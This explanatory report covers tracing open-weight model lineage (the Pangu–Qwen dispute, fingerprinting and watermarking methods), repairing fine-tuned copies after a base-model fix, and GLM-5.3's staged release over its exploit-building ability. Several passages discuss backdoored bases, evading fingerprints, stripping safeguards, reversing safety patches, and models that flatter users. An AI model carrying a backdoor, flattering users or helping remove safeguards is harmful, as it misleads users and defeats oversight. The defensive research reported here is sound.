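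Download counts can also understate use, because a hosting company may download a model once and run it for thousands of customers. This matters less for models with their safeguards removed, as *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025. People mostly have to run these models on machines they own or rent, where nobody counts how often they use them.

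A publisher who requires users to log in before downloading a model still gets no record of who downloads its derivatives hosted under other accounts.

Withdrawn models are also missing from the largest study. Longpre and colleagues included only models that were still public when they collected their data, so their figures include downloads of re-uploaded copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 but not of the copy Runway deleted. None of the studies include unpublished derivatives. A hospital that fine-tunes Gemma on its own records and keeps the result private adds one download to Google's count, or none if an employee brought the file on a disk.

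## Pangu and Qwen: identifying a model's parent from its weights

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters that it said it had trained from scratch. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI argued in a paper on GitHub that Huawei had built the model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Huawei had named no parent, so there was no declared link to check. If HonestAGI was right and Alibaba later found a backdoor in Qwen2.5-14B, a notice sent along declared links would not reach Pangu's users.

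*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measures how widely the weights are spread in each layer of a model. Pangu's pattern had an average correlation of 0.927 with Qwen2.5-14B's, where 1 is a perfect match. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. According to zhangxinyue (2025), Huawei's code still contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists a press report in which a former employee claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen.

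Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes its statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers ...". The lab acknowledged drawing on other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Reusing code without reusing weights could explain the copyright line, but it doesn't explain the correlation.

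No neutral party settled the matter. The paper lists six names but no institution, and the person who posted it on GitHub claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The post soon disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. Anyone could download both models and repeat the calculation, but Huawei held the best evidence, including its training logs and the copies of the weights saved during training. An auditor could have used a copy from the first days to check whether the model started from random numbers. Huawei does not appear to have shown anyone such a copy, and no platform or standards body was responsible for requesting one.

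### Why a fine-tune resembles its parent

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts them over trillions of words. Two models that start from different random weights end up with different weights, even if they learn from the same text. Zhang and Goldstein showed this in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) with four small models, one for each combination of two random starts and two sets of training text. Only the models that shared a random start had matching weights.

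A fine-tune starts from its parent's weights, and its maker usually changes each of them only slightly, because the parent can already do most of what the maker wants. Zhang and Goldstein also give a mathematical reason why traces of the parent survive longer training. A model's internal numbers can be reordered or rotated without changing its answers. Training adjusts weights only to improve the answers, so it doesn't push them in those directions, and that part of the random starting weights survives. This argument is exact only for some training methods, which don't include Adam, the most widely used. Zhang and Goldstein still found very strong matches after training on trillions of additional tokens.

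### Cosines, spreads and singular values

The simplest comparison takes weights from the same positions in both models. If *a* and *b* are the two lists of weights, their cosine is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Suppose three weights in a parent are 2, −1 and 3, and fine-tuning changes them to 2.1, −0.9 and 3.0. The cosine between the old and new weights is 0.999, close to the maximum of 1. Three numbers could match by luck, but two unrelated lists of half a million weights will almost always have a cosine within a few thousandths of zero.

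The cosine fails if somebody has reordered the model's neurons, the small computing units inside it. This can be done without changing the model's answers, much as the rows of a spreadsheet can be reordered without changing the total. But the weights at each position then no longer correspond to the parent's, so the cosine drops to about zero.

HonestAGI compared the four weight matrices of attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another. For each matrix, the group calculated the standard deviation of the weights in every layer, which does not depend on the order of the weights. This gives four curves for each model. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927.

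This reduces billions of weights to a few dozen points per curve. If two unrelated models both have more widely spread weights in their later layers, their curves will correlate. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested the measure in *Who Built This Model?*, a study of more than 110 pairs of models. A cut-off at 0.92 did not separate independently trained models from models of different sizes in the same series. (They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so their 0.92 may not exactly match HonestAGI's.) Ordinary fine-tunes scored 0.999 or 1.000 against their base models, well above Pangu's score.

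But HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen rather than fine-tuned it in the ordinary way, copying its weights into a larger model of another type and training that further. Pangu is a mixture of experts, a model in which only some parts run for each token. Huawei reported training it on 13 trillion tokens, which could pull the correlation well below 0.999. Yoon and colleagues also found that Pangu's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, closely matched Qwen's. Even models within the Qwen family correlated at only 0.4 to 0.9. The 0.927 correlation was therefore a good reason to investigate Huawei's account, but too weak to disprove it.

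Singular values give a test that also survives rotations. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. With lists of two numbers this can be drawn: the matrix turns a circle into an ellipse, and its singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's two axes. Rotating the circle beforehand or the ellipse afterwards changes where the axes point but not how long they are. For a matrix *W* and any rotations *U* and *V*,

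$$\sigma_i(UWV) = \sigma_i(W)$$

Reflections and reorderings leave the singular values unchanged too. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly the values fall from the largest. This measure uses only ratios, so multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change it either. Llama 3.1 and its fine-tune Tulu 3 both scored about 2.85, while the older Llama 2 clearly differed.

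Zhang and Goldstein instead calculate how likely a match is to arise by chance. Their method, MDIR, takes the table in which each model stores a row of numbers for every token, and searches for the reordering of columns that best lines up the two tables. The probability that unrelated models would agree this well is roughly

$$p \approx n!\; e^{-c^2/2}$$

where *n* is the number of columns and *c* measures the agreement, up to a maximum of *n*. The factor *n*! allows for all the reorderings that the method searched. In one test they gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a new vocabulary, discarded its old table and retrained the model on 12 billion tokens. With *n* at 896 and *c* at 325.9, *p* was about 10 to the power of −20,806. Coincidence is out of the question if unrelated models really do start from independent random numbers. But *p* does not tell an investigator which model came first, or whether both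 descend from a third.

Zhang and Goldstein compared five methods on LeaFBench, a public collection of related and unrelated models. PDF is HonestAGI's measure.

| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Related pairs found when 1% of unrelated pairs raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How the models respond to small changes in input | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same texts | 89.2% | 63.4% |
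| HuRef | Combinations of weights that reordering leaves unchanged | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| PDF | Spread of attention weights by layer | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MDIR | Alignment of weight matrices | 100% | 100% |

These scores are for models whose makers had not rearranged the attention weights to hide the models' origins. Pangu would be a harder case than most of these models. Zhang and Goldstein included it in a separate comparison of 25 models and listed it under "Models of unclear origin".

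### modelDNA, a scanner that runs on a laptop

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) combines several of these measures in a free tool. A model file usually begins with an index of where each matrix is stored. The tool reads this index, then downloads only selected parts of the file. From each large matrix it takes 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights, at positions that depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so it reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. For a model with 7 billion weights, the process takes about two minutes and downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes.

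The tool compares these samples with stored ones from 37 base models and turns the similarities into a probability. At 0.90 or above it names a parent, and between 0.50 and 0.90 it reports suggestive but inconclusive evidence.

It can also read many quantized files by converting the sampled weights back to approximately their original values. For a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, it read 149 megabytes of a 4.4-gigabyte file. A file hash would not have matched this copy to the original model, but the cosine similarity between them was 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

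Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models whose publishers had documented their parents. They scored 13 of these against eight candidate parents, and the tool identified the right parent every time. None of the 107 unrelated pairs scored as high as 0.90. One scored 0.66, which falls in the inconclusive band, although the paper describes that band as empty.

This is a very small test. Even with no false alarms in 107 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.8% (the 95% upper limit). At that rate, a platform that scanned a million unrelated models would wrongly name a parent for 28,000 of them. The uncertainty is larger still because the 107 pairs reuse the same few models. Thirteen correct answers out of 13 are also consistent with a tool that misses one derivative in five. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that the set is small and plan to extend it to 300 pairs.

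They scored the other two models separately because they expected the tool to struggle with them. One was a quantized copy in a format that the tool cannot fully read. The tool gave no verdict on that copy but ranked its true parent first. The other was SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had stacked layers from Mistral-7B to build a deeper model. The tool found no match for it, but MDIR correctly showed that SOLAR consists of Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24, as SOLAR's documentation states. A platform would do better to run both tools than to rely on one.

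### Recovering the recipe of a merge

Redoing a merge with a corrected parent requires knowing the original proportions, which modelDNA can often recover. Suppose a weight is 0.98 in one parent, 1.02 in the other and 1.008 in the merge. If the two shares add up to one, the second parent's share is (1.008 − 0.98)/(1.02 − 0.98), or 70%.

In a real merge the weights don't all give exactly the same answer. The tool therefore uses least squares, which finds the shares with the smallest total squared error over about half a million sampled weights:

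$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \alpha_i\,(x_i - x_0)$$

Here *y* is the merged model, *x*₀ is one parent or the parents' common base model, and each *α* is the proportion of another parent *x* in the merge. The proportion of *x*₀ is one minus the sum of the *α* values.

The parents are usually fine-tunes of the same base, with cosine similarities of 0.99 or more. Because they are so similar, without the rule that the shares add up to one, the calculation could swap one parent for another and barely change the error. Subtracting *x*₀ removes most of what the parents have in common and leaves the changes each fine-tune made.

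Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on merged models with published recipes. Monarch-7B combines three models in shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, which the method estimated as 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. In NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, the shares vary by layer. For its attention layers, the estimated shares had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones.

The user has to supply the list of possible parents, and a wrong list gives a misleading recipe. When the list for one model contained its grandparents but not its real parent, the tool assigned a 44% share to a grandparent. Nobody can tell from the shares whether a fault, such as a backdoor in one parent, survived the merge.

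### Reconstructing whole family trees

MoTHer (2024) and Model Atlas (2025), two projects by Horwitz and colleagues, extend such comparisons to whole populations of models. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, both projects reconstruct family trees from the distances between models' weights and assumptions about the trees' usual structure. The assumptions are necessary because the distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't show which one is the parent. Both projects still have trouble with undocumented merges and with distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers.

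In a recall, it matters which model is the parent, because faults pass only from parent to derivative. Upload dates can help show this, though re-uploads make them unreliable. MDIR also can't determine which of two relatives is closer to a third model.

Chen and colleagues' second measure estimates how far a derivative has moved from its base. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the same set of examples, its similarity to the base was 0.976, 0.935, 0.903 and 0.889, respectively. An investigator with hundreds of derivatives to check might start with those that changed least, because a fault may be most likely to survive in them. This is a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it.

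### Marks planted before release

A developer can also plant a watermark in a model before publishing it. Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds. The software adds one kind while the model generates text, and a user can switch it off. The other kind is in the weights themselves, and can be a faint pattern of noise or an unusual behaviour that the developer trains into the model.

In June 2024, one such behaviour helped to expose Llama3-V, another project's model, as a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model that processes images. MiniCPM's developers had trained their model to read rare characters from ancient Chinese bamboo slips. Llama3-V could read them too, which was very unlikely for a model developed independently.

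*KinGuard* (2026) describes a version of this test that the developer sets up in advance by training the model on a set of special texts, each repeated 300 times. To check a suspect model, an investigator gives it the first half of each text and compares its continuation with the real second half. A descendant of the marked model should do better on these texts than on similar texts that the developer left out of training. The test needs only the model's answers, so it could also work on a model running on a company's own servers, where outsiders can't read the weights.

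Later changes to the model can damage these marks. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, write that marks in the weights are vulnerable to fine-tuning and to pruning, the removal of less important weights. Marks based on behaviour can fail when fine-tuning changes that behaviour. Casper and colleagues also point out that a mark strong enough to survive tends to be easier to notice. Nobody can add a mark to copies already downloaded, so for existing models investigators have to rely on fingerprints such as singular values, which need no preparation.

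### Distillation, evasion and false accusations

Distillation leaves no trace of the teacher in the student's weights. If somebody trains a Llama model on answers from a Qwen model, every weight test will correctly identify it as a Llama. Yet the answers may have passed on some of Qwen's faults, such as a habit of flattering users or a willingness to help with attacks. Comparing the models' behaviour may reveal the connection, but this is weaker evidence than matching weights, since unrelated models often give very similar answers to the same questions.

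A determined evader can also defeat fingerprints. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a 2025 study by Nasery and colleagues that defeated several that researchers had considered robust. But crude disguises work badly. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the weights to the token table of Qwen3-0.6B. The model's score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 50.4% to 27.1%, barely better than guessing, but MDIR's measure of agreement was still 99.8% of its maximum.

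How much evasion matters depends on who publishes the derived model. A company that passes off another's model as its own has a strong reason to disguise the weights, while people who publish models with the safeguards removed probably have less reason, since naming a well-known base model helps attract users.

An accuser can also cheat, by choosing the input that the test uses. *SELF* (2025) shows that this can make Qwen1.5-7B look closely related to Llama-2-7B under HuRef, although the two are unrelated. Fixing the inputs in advance and letting others repeat the test would prevent this particular trick. Shang and colleagues propose giving both models to a trusted authority, which would compare them. Such a body could have asked Huawei for copies of its model from early in training.

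HonestAGI's paper claimed much more than its measurements could show. It accused Huawei of possible "fabrication in technical reporting" and suggested that Pangu's main contributors probably knew of misconduct, though weights can't reveal what anyone knew. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than missing a derived model, so their tool reports only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another's, and shows typical scores for unrelated models for comparison.

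In a recall, the harm from a false match depends on what the platform does with it. The maker of an unrelated model loses an hour checking a mistaken warning, but if the platform deletes the model, everyone who depends on its page loses access. A platform could therefore send warnings on fairly weak evidence, but test for the fault itself before removing anything.

### What a platform could find

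Hugging Face could use modelDNA or a similar tool to look for descendants of a faulty model among the many uploads that declare no parent. It would only need to compare each hosted model with the faulty one, not build a complete family tree. At two minutes per comparison, checking 2.9 million models would take one computer 11 years, or a thousand computers four days. Hugging Face could probably go faster, since it already has the files and many repositories contain no usable weights. It could also scan each new upload as it arrives.

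Such a scan would miss every copy that is not on the platform. The tool also works on local files, so the hospital that fine-tuned Gemma on its own records could scan its copy, and would have good reason to if the fault were a backdoor. Someone who keeps a private copy of a model for its harmful abilities would have no reason to scan it.

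## Llama 3.0 to 3.1: moving a correction into fine-tuned copies

Suppose the hospital's scan shows that its private model descends from a base with a backdoor, and that the developer has since published corrected weights. Downloading them would give the hospital a clean base model that has not been trained on its records. To correct its own model, the hospital can either repeat the fine-tuning on the new base or try to add the correction to the model it already has.

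Repeating the fine-tuning is more dependable, because the training starts from corrected weights. But it requires the original data and settings, and the hospital may have since deleted the patient records. It also takes computing time, which grows with the number of derivatives. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a provider with 2,000 adapters. If each takes four hours to retrain on one data-centre chip, every update of the base requires 8,000 chip-hours.

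### Adding the difference between two versions

The alternative needs no training. For every weight, the holder subtracts the old base from the new one and adds the difference to the fine-tune:

$$W_{\text{fixed}} = W_{\text{tuned}} + (W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}})$$

Here is the calculation for three invented weights.

| Weight | Old base | Corrected base | Fine-tune of the old base | Fine-tune with the correction added |
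|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| B | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.26 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Only the fine-tuning changed A and only the correction changed B, so the repaired model keeps both changes in full. The fine-tuning and the correction moved C in opposite directions, so C is 0.78 in the repaired model, although the correction was meant to raise it above 0.80.

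The same sum can be written as W_new + (W_tuned − W_old), which adds the fine-tuning to the corrected base. Moving a correction into a fine-tune is therefore the same operation as moving a fine-tune onto a corrected base, so experiments on one are evidence about the other.

The subtraction works only if every weight has a counterpart in the other version. According to *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), for example, Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, while Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers, mostly of a different kind, and a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. Even models of the same shape may not correspond if they started from different random weights, so the method in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) reorders the neurons before adding the difference. Neither problem arises if the developer made the correction by training the old weights a little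 further.

The correction and the fine-tuning also have to be nearly independent, even where they change different weights, because a model multiplies its weights together across layers. Suppose the strength of a fault is the product of two weights, 2 × 3 = 6, and the correction halves it to 3 by lowering the first weight to 1. If fine-tuning has raised the second weight to 8, the corrected fine-tune has a fault of 1 × 8 = 8, which is worse than the uncorrected base model's 6.

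The holder needs both the old base and the new one, and the old one may be hard to find. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 57% of major and 65% of minor version releases were missing from the owners' repositories.

### The experiment with Llama

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tried the method on Llama 3.0 and 3.1, two versions of Meta's 8-billion-weight model. They took the changes that had turned the Llama 3.0 base into Llama 3.0 Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, and added them to the Llama 3.1 base. The table gives the percentage scores.

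| Test | Llama 3.0 Instruct | Llama 3.1 base plus the 3.0 fine-tuning | Official Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 81.1 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 28.8 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| School science (ARC) | 82.4 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.5 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 64.9 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 76.6 | 83.3 | 80.5 |

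The Llama 3.0 fine-tuning still worked when it was moved to the Llama 3.1 base model. The merged model scored 1.3 points lower than Llama 3.0 Instruct on school maths but higher on every other test, with a real improvement in following instructions. However, it scored 20 points lower than the official Llama 3.1 Instruct on competition maths. The two base models differ by at most two points on any of these tests, so most of Meta's progress evidently came from new fine-tuning, which a holder who carries over the old fine-tuning doesn't get.

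These scores also can't show whether a correction in the base would reach the fine-tune, because changing the base made little difference to the test results.

A second experiment is closer to the hospital's situation. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on three languages and moved the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a general-knowledge test, the Malagasy model rose from 30.8% to 32.3% and the Turkish one stayed at 43.2%, far above the 27.7% that Llama 3.1 Instruct scored in Turkish without those changes. The Sinhala model rose from 29.0% to 32.3%, but its owner would have done better to drop the fine-tune and use Llama 3.1 Instruct, which scored 33.0% without any extra training in Sinhala.

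The result depends heavily on how far apart the two bases are. The group took five snapshots from the training of OLMo 2 7B, another open-weight model, and fine-tuned each on the same maths problems. Before fine-tuning, the final snapshot scored 65.5% on school maths. Adding the weight changes learned on the previous snapshot raised its score to 77.1%, slightly better than fine-tuning the final snapshot directly (75.5%). Adding the changes learned on the earliest snapshot instead lowered its score from 65.5% to 19.6%.

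Further training raised even that bad merge to 78.6%. A holder who still has the fine-tuning data can therefore add the difference first and then fine-tune. In these experiments, that also took fewer steps than starting from the plain base. A safety correction probably changes the weights much less than months of pretraining do, so it should be one of the easier changes to transfer.

### Adding back lost refusals

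Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless, so a derivative may need a safety repair even if its base had no fault. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, repaired such models by adding a "safety vector" to their weights. To make the vector, they trained a copy of Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful answers to 100 questions, then subtracted the copy's weights from the original's. They added half of this vector to versions of the model that they had fine-tuned for Chinese, Hindi, English, code and maths.

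Across three sets of harmful questions, the share of unsafe answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for models fine-tuned with adapters. For models with all their weights fine-tuned, the paper reports a fall from 9.2% to 1.5%, though the figures in its tables average 10.9% and 2.0%. Task scores fell only slightly, by about 2.4% of their value with adapters and 0.5% with full fine-tuning. The largest loss was in programming with an adapter, where the model solved 24 of 164 problems instead of 26.

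The repair worked less well in other languages. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked the adapter models harmful questions in Chinese, the repair reduced the share of unsafe answers from 55% to 38%, compared with 15% for the original Llama 2. A holder who tested the repaired model only in English would have missed most of this shortfall.

*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) compares adding a correction to a fine-tuned model with repeating the fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, and 15 of the 16 resulting models refused harmful requests less often than the models they came from. The table gives refusal rates for four of the 16, averaged over seven tests. The last column shows the rates after fine-tuning again from the base model with a method that protects refusals.

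| Fine-tune | Before repair | Safety difference added | Fine-tuning repeated with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% |

Addition takes seconds and was enough for the maths model, which had lost little. For models that fine-tuning had damaged more, repeating the fine-tuning worked much better. The highest refusal rates should be read with some caution, because the original Llama 3.1 8B refused only 80.3% of the time, and a model can raise its rate by refusing nearly everything.

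The result also depends on how strongly the safety difference is added. The group fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, after which its refusals of harmful requests on one test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Adding the safety difference at full strength reduced refusals further, to 13.5%, and lowered the model's score on a medical exam from about 51% to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. At a fifth of that strength, refusals rose to 72.0% and the exam score was 50.0%. *EnchTable* (2025) therefore scales the safety difference to about the size of the change that fine-tuning made.

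These researchers mostly repaired models that they had fine-tuned themselves. A developer would have to repair models that strangers had fine-tuned, and Han and Takahashi (2026) tried this in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They computed one patch from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and applied it to eight public relatives of that model. Before the patch, the eight averaged 4.9 points below the Instruct model on safety. The gap was 3.1 points without the untuned base model, which the paper counts among the eight. The patch raised the average by about 8.5 points, with little change in needless refusals or general ability. On Qwen models, the trade-off between safety and those other measures was sharper. The patch is a small file that anyone holding a copy of the model can load or remove, so it is easy to try.

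Researchers disagree about why such repairs sometimes damage other abilities. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a part of the weight changes that affects only safety. They fine-tuned models on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the change that lay along the main directions of the earlier safety training. Harmfulness and maths ability fell together. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a more hopeful result for Llama 3 8B. It measures how the model's error changes as the weights move slightly, and finds that fine-tuning altered this pattern by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general text. Both results could be right if fine-tuning leaves most of a model's safety training in place but the same weights also serve other purposes.

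### Old adapters on a new base

An adapter is stored separately from the base model's weights, so it can be added to a corrected base without first subtracting the old one, but it may work badly there. Chen and colleagues trained adapters to label films as each of 19 users did, then moved them from Qwen3-4B to a later version with the same architecture. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points, and the models mislabelled 23% of the films they had previously labelled correctly. Apple's documentation describes adapters for its on-device model as tied to a particular version of the base.

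In the *ReLoRA* experiments, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on general instructions and combined the resulting change with an old adapter that sorted documents into 20 topics. Adding both at full strength gave an accuracy of 35.6%. Searching for better proportions raised it to 77.2%, with the change to the base multiplied by 0.6 and the adapter by 1.9. If the change to the base were a safety correction, a search based only on task accuracy could weaken it in the same way.

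Retraining the adapter removes most of the difference between methods. On the same updated base, adapters trained from scratch averaged 88.8% across six tasks, and those that started from the tuned combination averaged 89.9%. The combination mainly saved time, reaching the target accuracy on one task in 8 hours instead of 71.

*Heirloom* describes how to retrain an adapter without the original labels. The old model labels the stored inputs, and a new adapter is trained to give the same answers on the new base. One upgrade took 38 minutes and a fifth of the battery on a phone, and accuracy on the film task stayed about the same. But training on the old model's answers is risky if that model needs fixing. With only 15 film labels, little of a fault can pass to the new adapter, but an adapter trained on a faulty chatbot's free-form answers could learn the same fault.

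### Which programs receive the corrected files

The line of code that loads a model partly determines whether its holder gets a corrected base. The loading instructions that Hugging Face displays for Gemma 4 E4B give the model's name but no revision, so a program that follows them can pick up the newest files when it next starts with an internet connection. A program that is already running keeps the old weights in memory until someone restarts it.

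Programs pinned to a revision and machines that work offline keep using the old files. A full fine-tune contains its own altered copy of the base model's weights, and loading it doesn't download the base, so changing these settings can't bring it the correction.

The usual commands for running a compressed model at home, such as those Hugging Face gives for a Qwen model, download it from a redistributor's repository. Even a fresh download therefore includes the correction only if the redistributor has already converted the corrected weights.

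Adding the difference directly to a compressed file is a poor substitute because the file stores numbers coarsely. If it could store only steps of 0.1, weight C would be 0.8 both before the correction (0.80) and after it (0.83). Among billions of weights, some would round to a different step, so part of the correction would remain. Even a quantization made properly from corrected weights needs its own test, because rounding can remove part of the correction there too.

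The best-documented corrections concern the small text files that come with a model. Microsoft released Phi-4 with errors in its chat template and in its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. In January 2025, Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth, a redistributor, found the errors and published corrected compressed copies ahead of Microsoft (Willison, *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*).

After Google repaired Gemma 4 in July 2026, the redistributor that had updated two compressed models within three days took longer with the 12B model. According to danielhanchen, that model received an "official chat template update" only on 24 July, nine days after Google's change, unless the entry refers to a later one. Google's change log for the 31B model lists at least three template corrections since release and an addition to the template settings on 20 July, so redistributors had to keep checking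 for updates.

These times probably understate how long a correction to the weights would take. A template can be rewritten inside an existing compressed file, according to one model's page on Hugging Face, but new weights require converting and uploading every compressed version again. Nobody seems to have published how long redistributors take to do that after a safety fix.

Correcting a file doesn't always correct what the user runs. In the forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user found the right template inside several redistributors' Gemma files, but Ollama received a much shorter one when it fetched them from Hugging Face. The holder therefore has to test the running program as well as check the file.

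### Testing the repaired copy

The developer's safety tests cover its own corrected model, but a fine-tuned copy with the correction added is a new set of weights that nobody has tested. General tests can also miss failures specific to the copy's job. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on a general safety test fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but the share of its answers to a fair-lending test that justified decisions by sex, religion or another protected characteristic rose from 67% to 96%. After a weight repair, the general score was 93.5%, higher than before the fine-tuning, while the share of biased answers had fallen only to 92%, so a bank that checked only the general score could have put the model back into service.

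The hospital should therefore test its repaired model for the backdoor, ordinary refusals and performance on medical work, and compare the results with the old model's. If the developer can't publish the backdoor's trigger, it could give the hospital a private test or run one itself.

The holder of each copy must do all of this work, so only the copies of people who want the repair get fixed. Subtracting the correction from a repaired model brings the fault back, and Han and Takahashi acknowledge this kind of misuse as a risk of publishing safety patches.

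A developer who has withdrawn a dangerous version should be especially careful about publishing the difference between the old and new weights to help makers of fine-tunes. Anyone with the new weights could subtract that difference and recover the withdrawn model exactly. This matters little if the problem is a backdoor that holders want removed, and the published difference would save them from having to find the old base model.

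## GLM-5.3: staged release, altered copies and a partial takedown

Developers can't take a model back after publishing it, but they can control how quickly they release it. In August 2026 the Beijing company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, did this with GLM-5.3, a language model with 753 billion weights that had become better at attacking software than the company expected. Before publishing the weights, Z.AI let security specialists test the model and sold access to it through its own servers. A month later people were sharing copies without the safeguards, and Hugging Face had to decide which of them to remove.

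### Two weeks in August

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August but held back the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay the public release for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Until then, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.AI acknowledged on X that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

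The partners included Tsinghua University, Nankai University and security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). Their work must have begun before the announcement, because Z.AI published results from it the same day. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel.

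SiliconANGLE reported in mid-August that the middle stage was also open. Subscribers to Z.AI's coding service could already use GLM-5.3, though the company kept the most sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, 14 days after the announcement, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.AI's restrictions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their models that are most capable of attacks, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out.

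Until 28 August, Z.AI could have stopped the staged release and changed the model or switched it off, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, because every request from a partner or subscriber presumably went through systems that Z.AI controlled. The benefit of the delay therefore depends on what people did during that time.

Z.AI allowed two weeks after publishing its ledger, which is very little time to repair the software in which the model had found flaws. Log4j's volunteers took 16 days to patch a single flaw after it was privately reported, and administrators then had to install the patch. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, 12% of reported flaws had a released patch after seven months. At that rate, fewer than 300 of the 2,436 flaws found by Z.AI's model would have a patch after seven months.

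Z.AI could also use the time to improve the safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, say it added systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring can protect Z.AI's own service, but people who run the weights on their own machines can leave both out. Only the effects of the training are part of the weights, and other people can remove them with further training.

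### Tests of GLM-5.3's attacks

An attacker who finds a software flaw still needs an exploit, a program or file that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner doesn't want, such as reading private files. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its own Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because the model could build complete exploits without human help. GLM-5.3 can also do this, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study that Anthropic published on 29 September.

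The table combines the study's main counts, from *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), with one result from Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*.

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Closed model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, 869 tasks with six hours for each | Z.AI | 39 | 130 | 293 (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | Anthropic | – | 50 | 56 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
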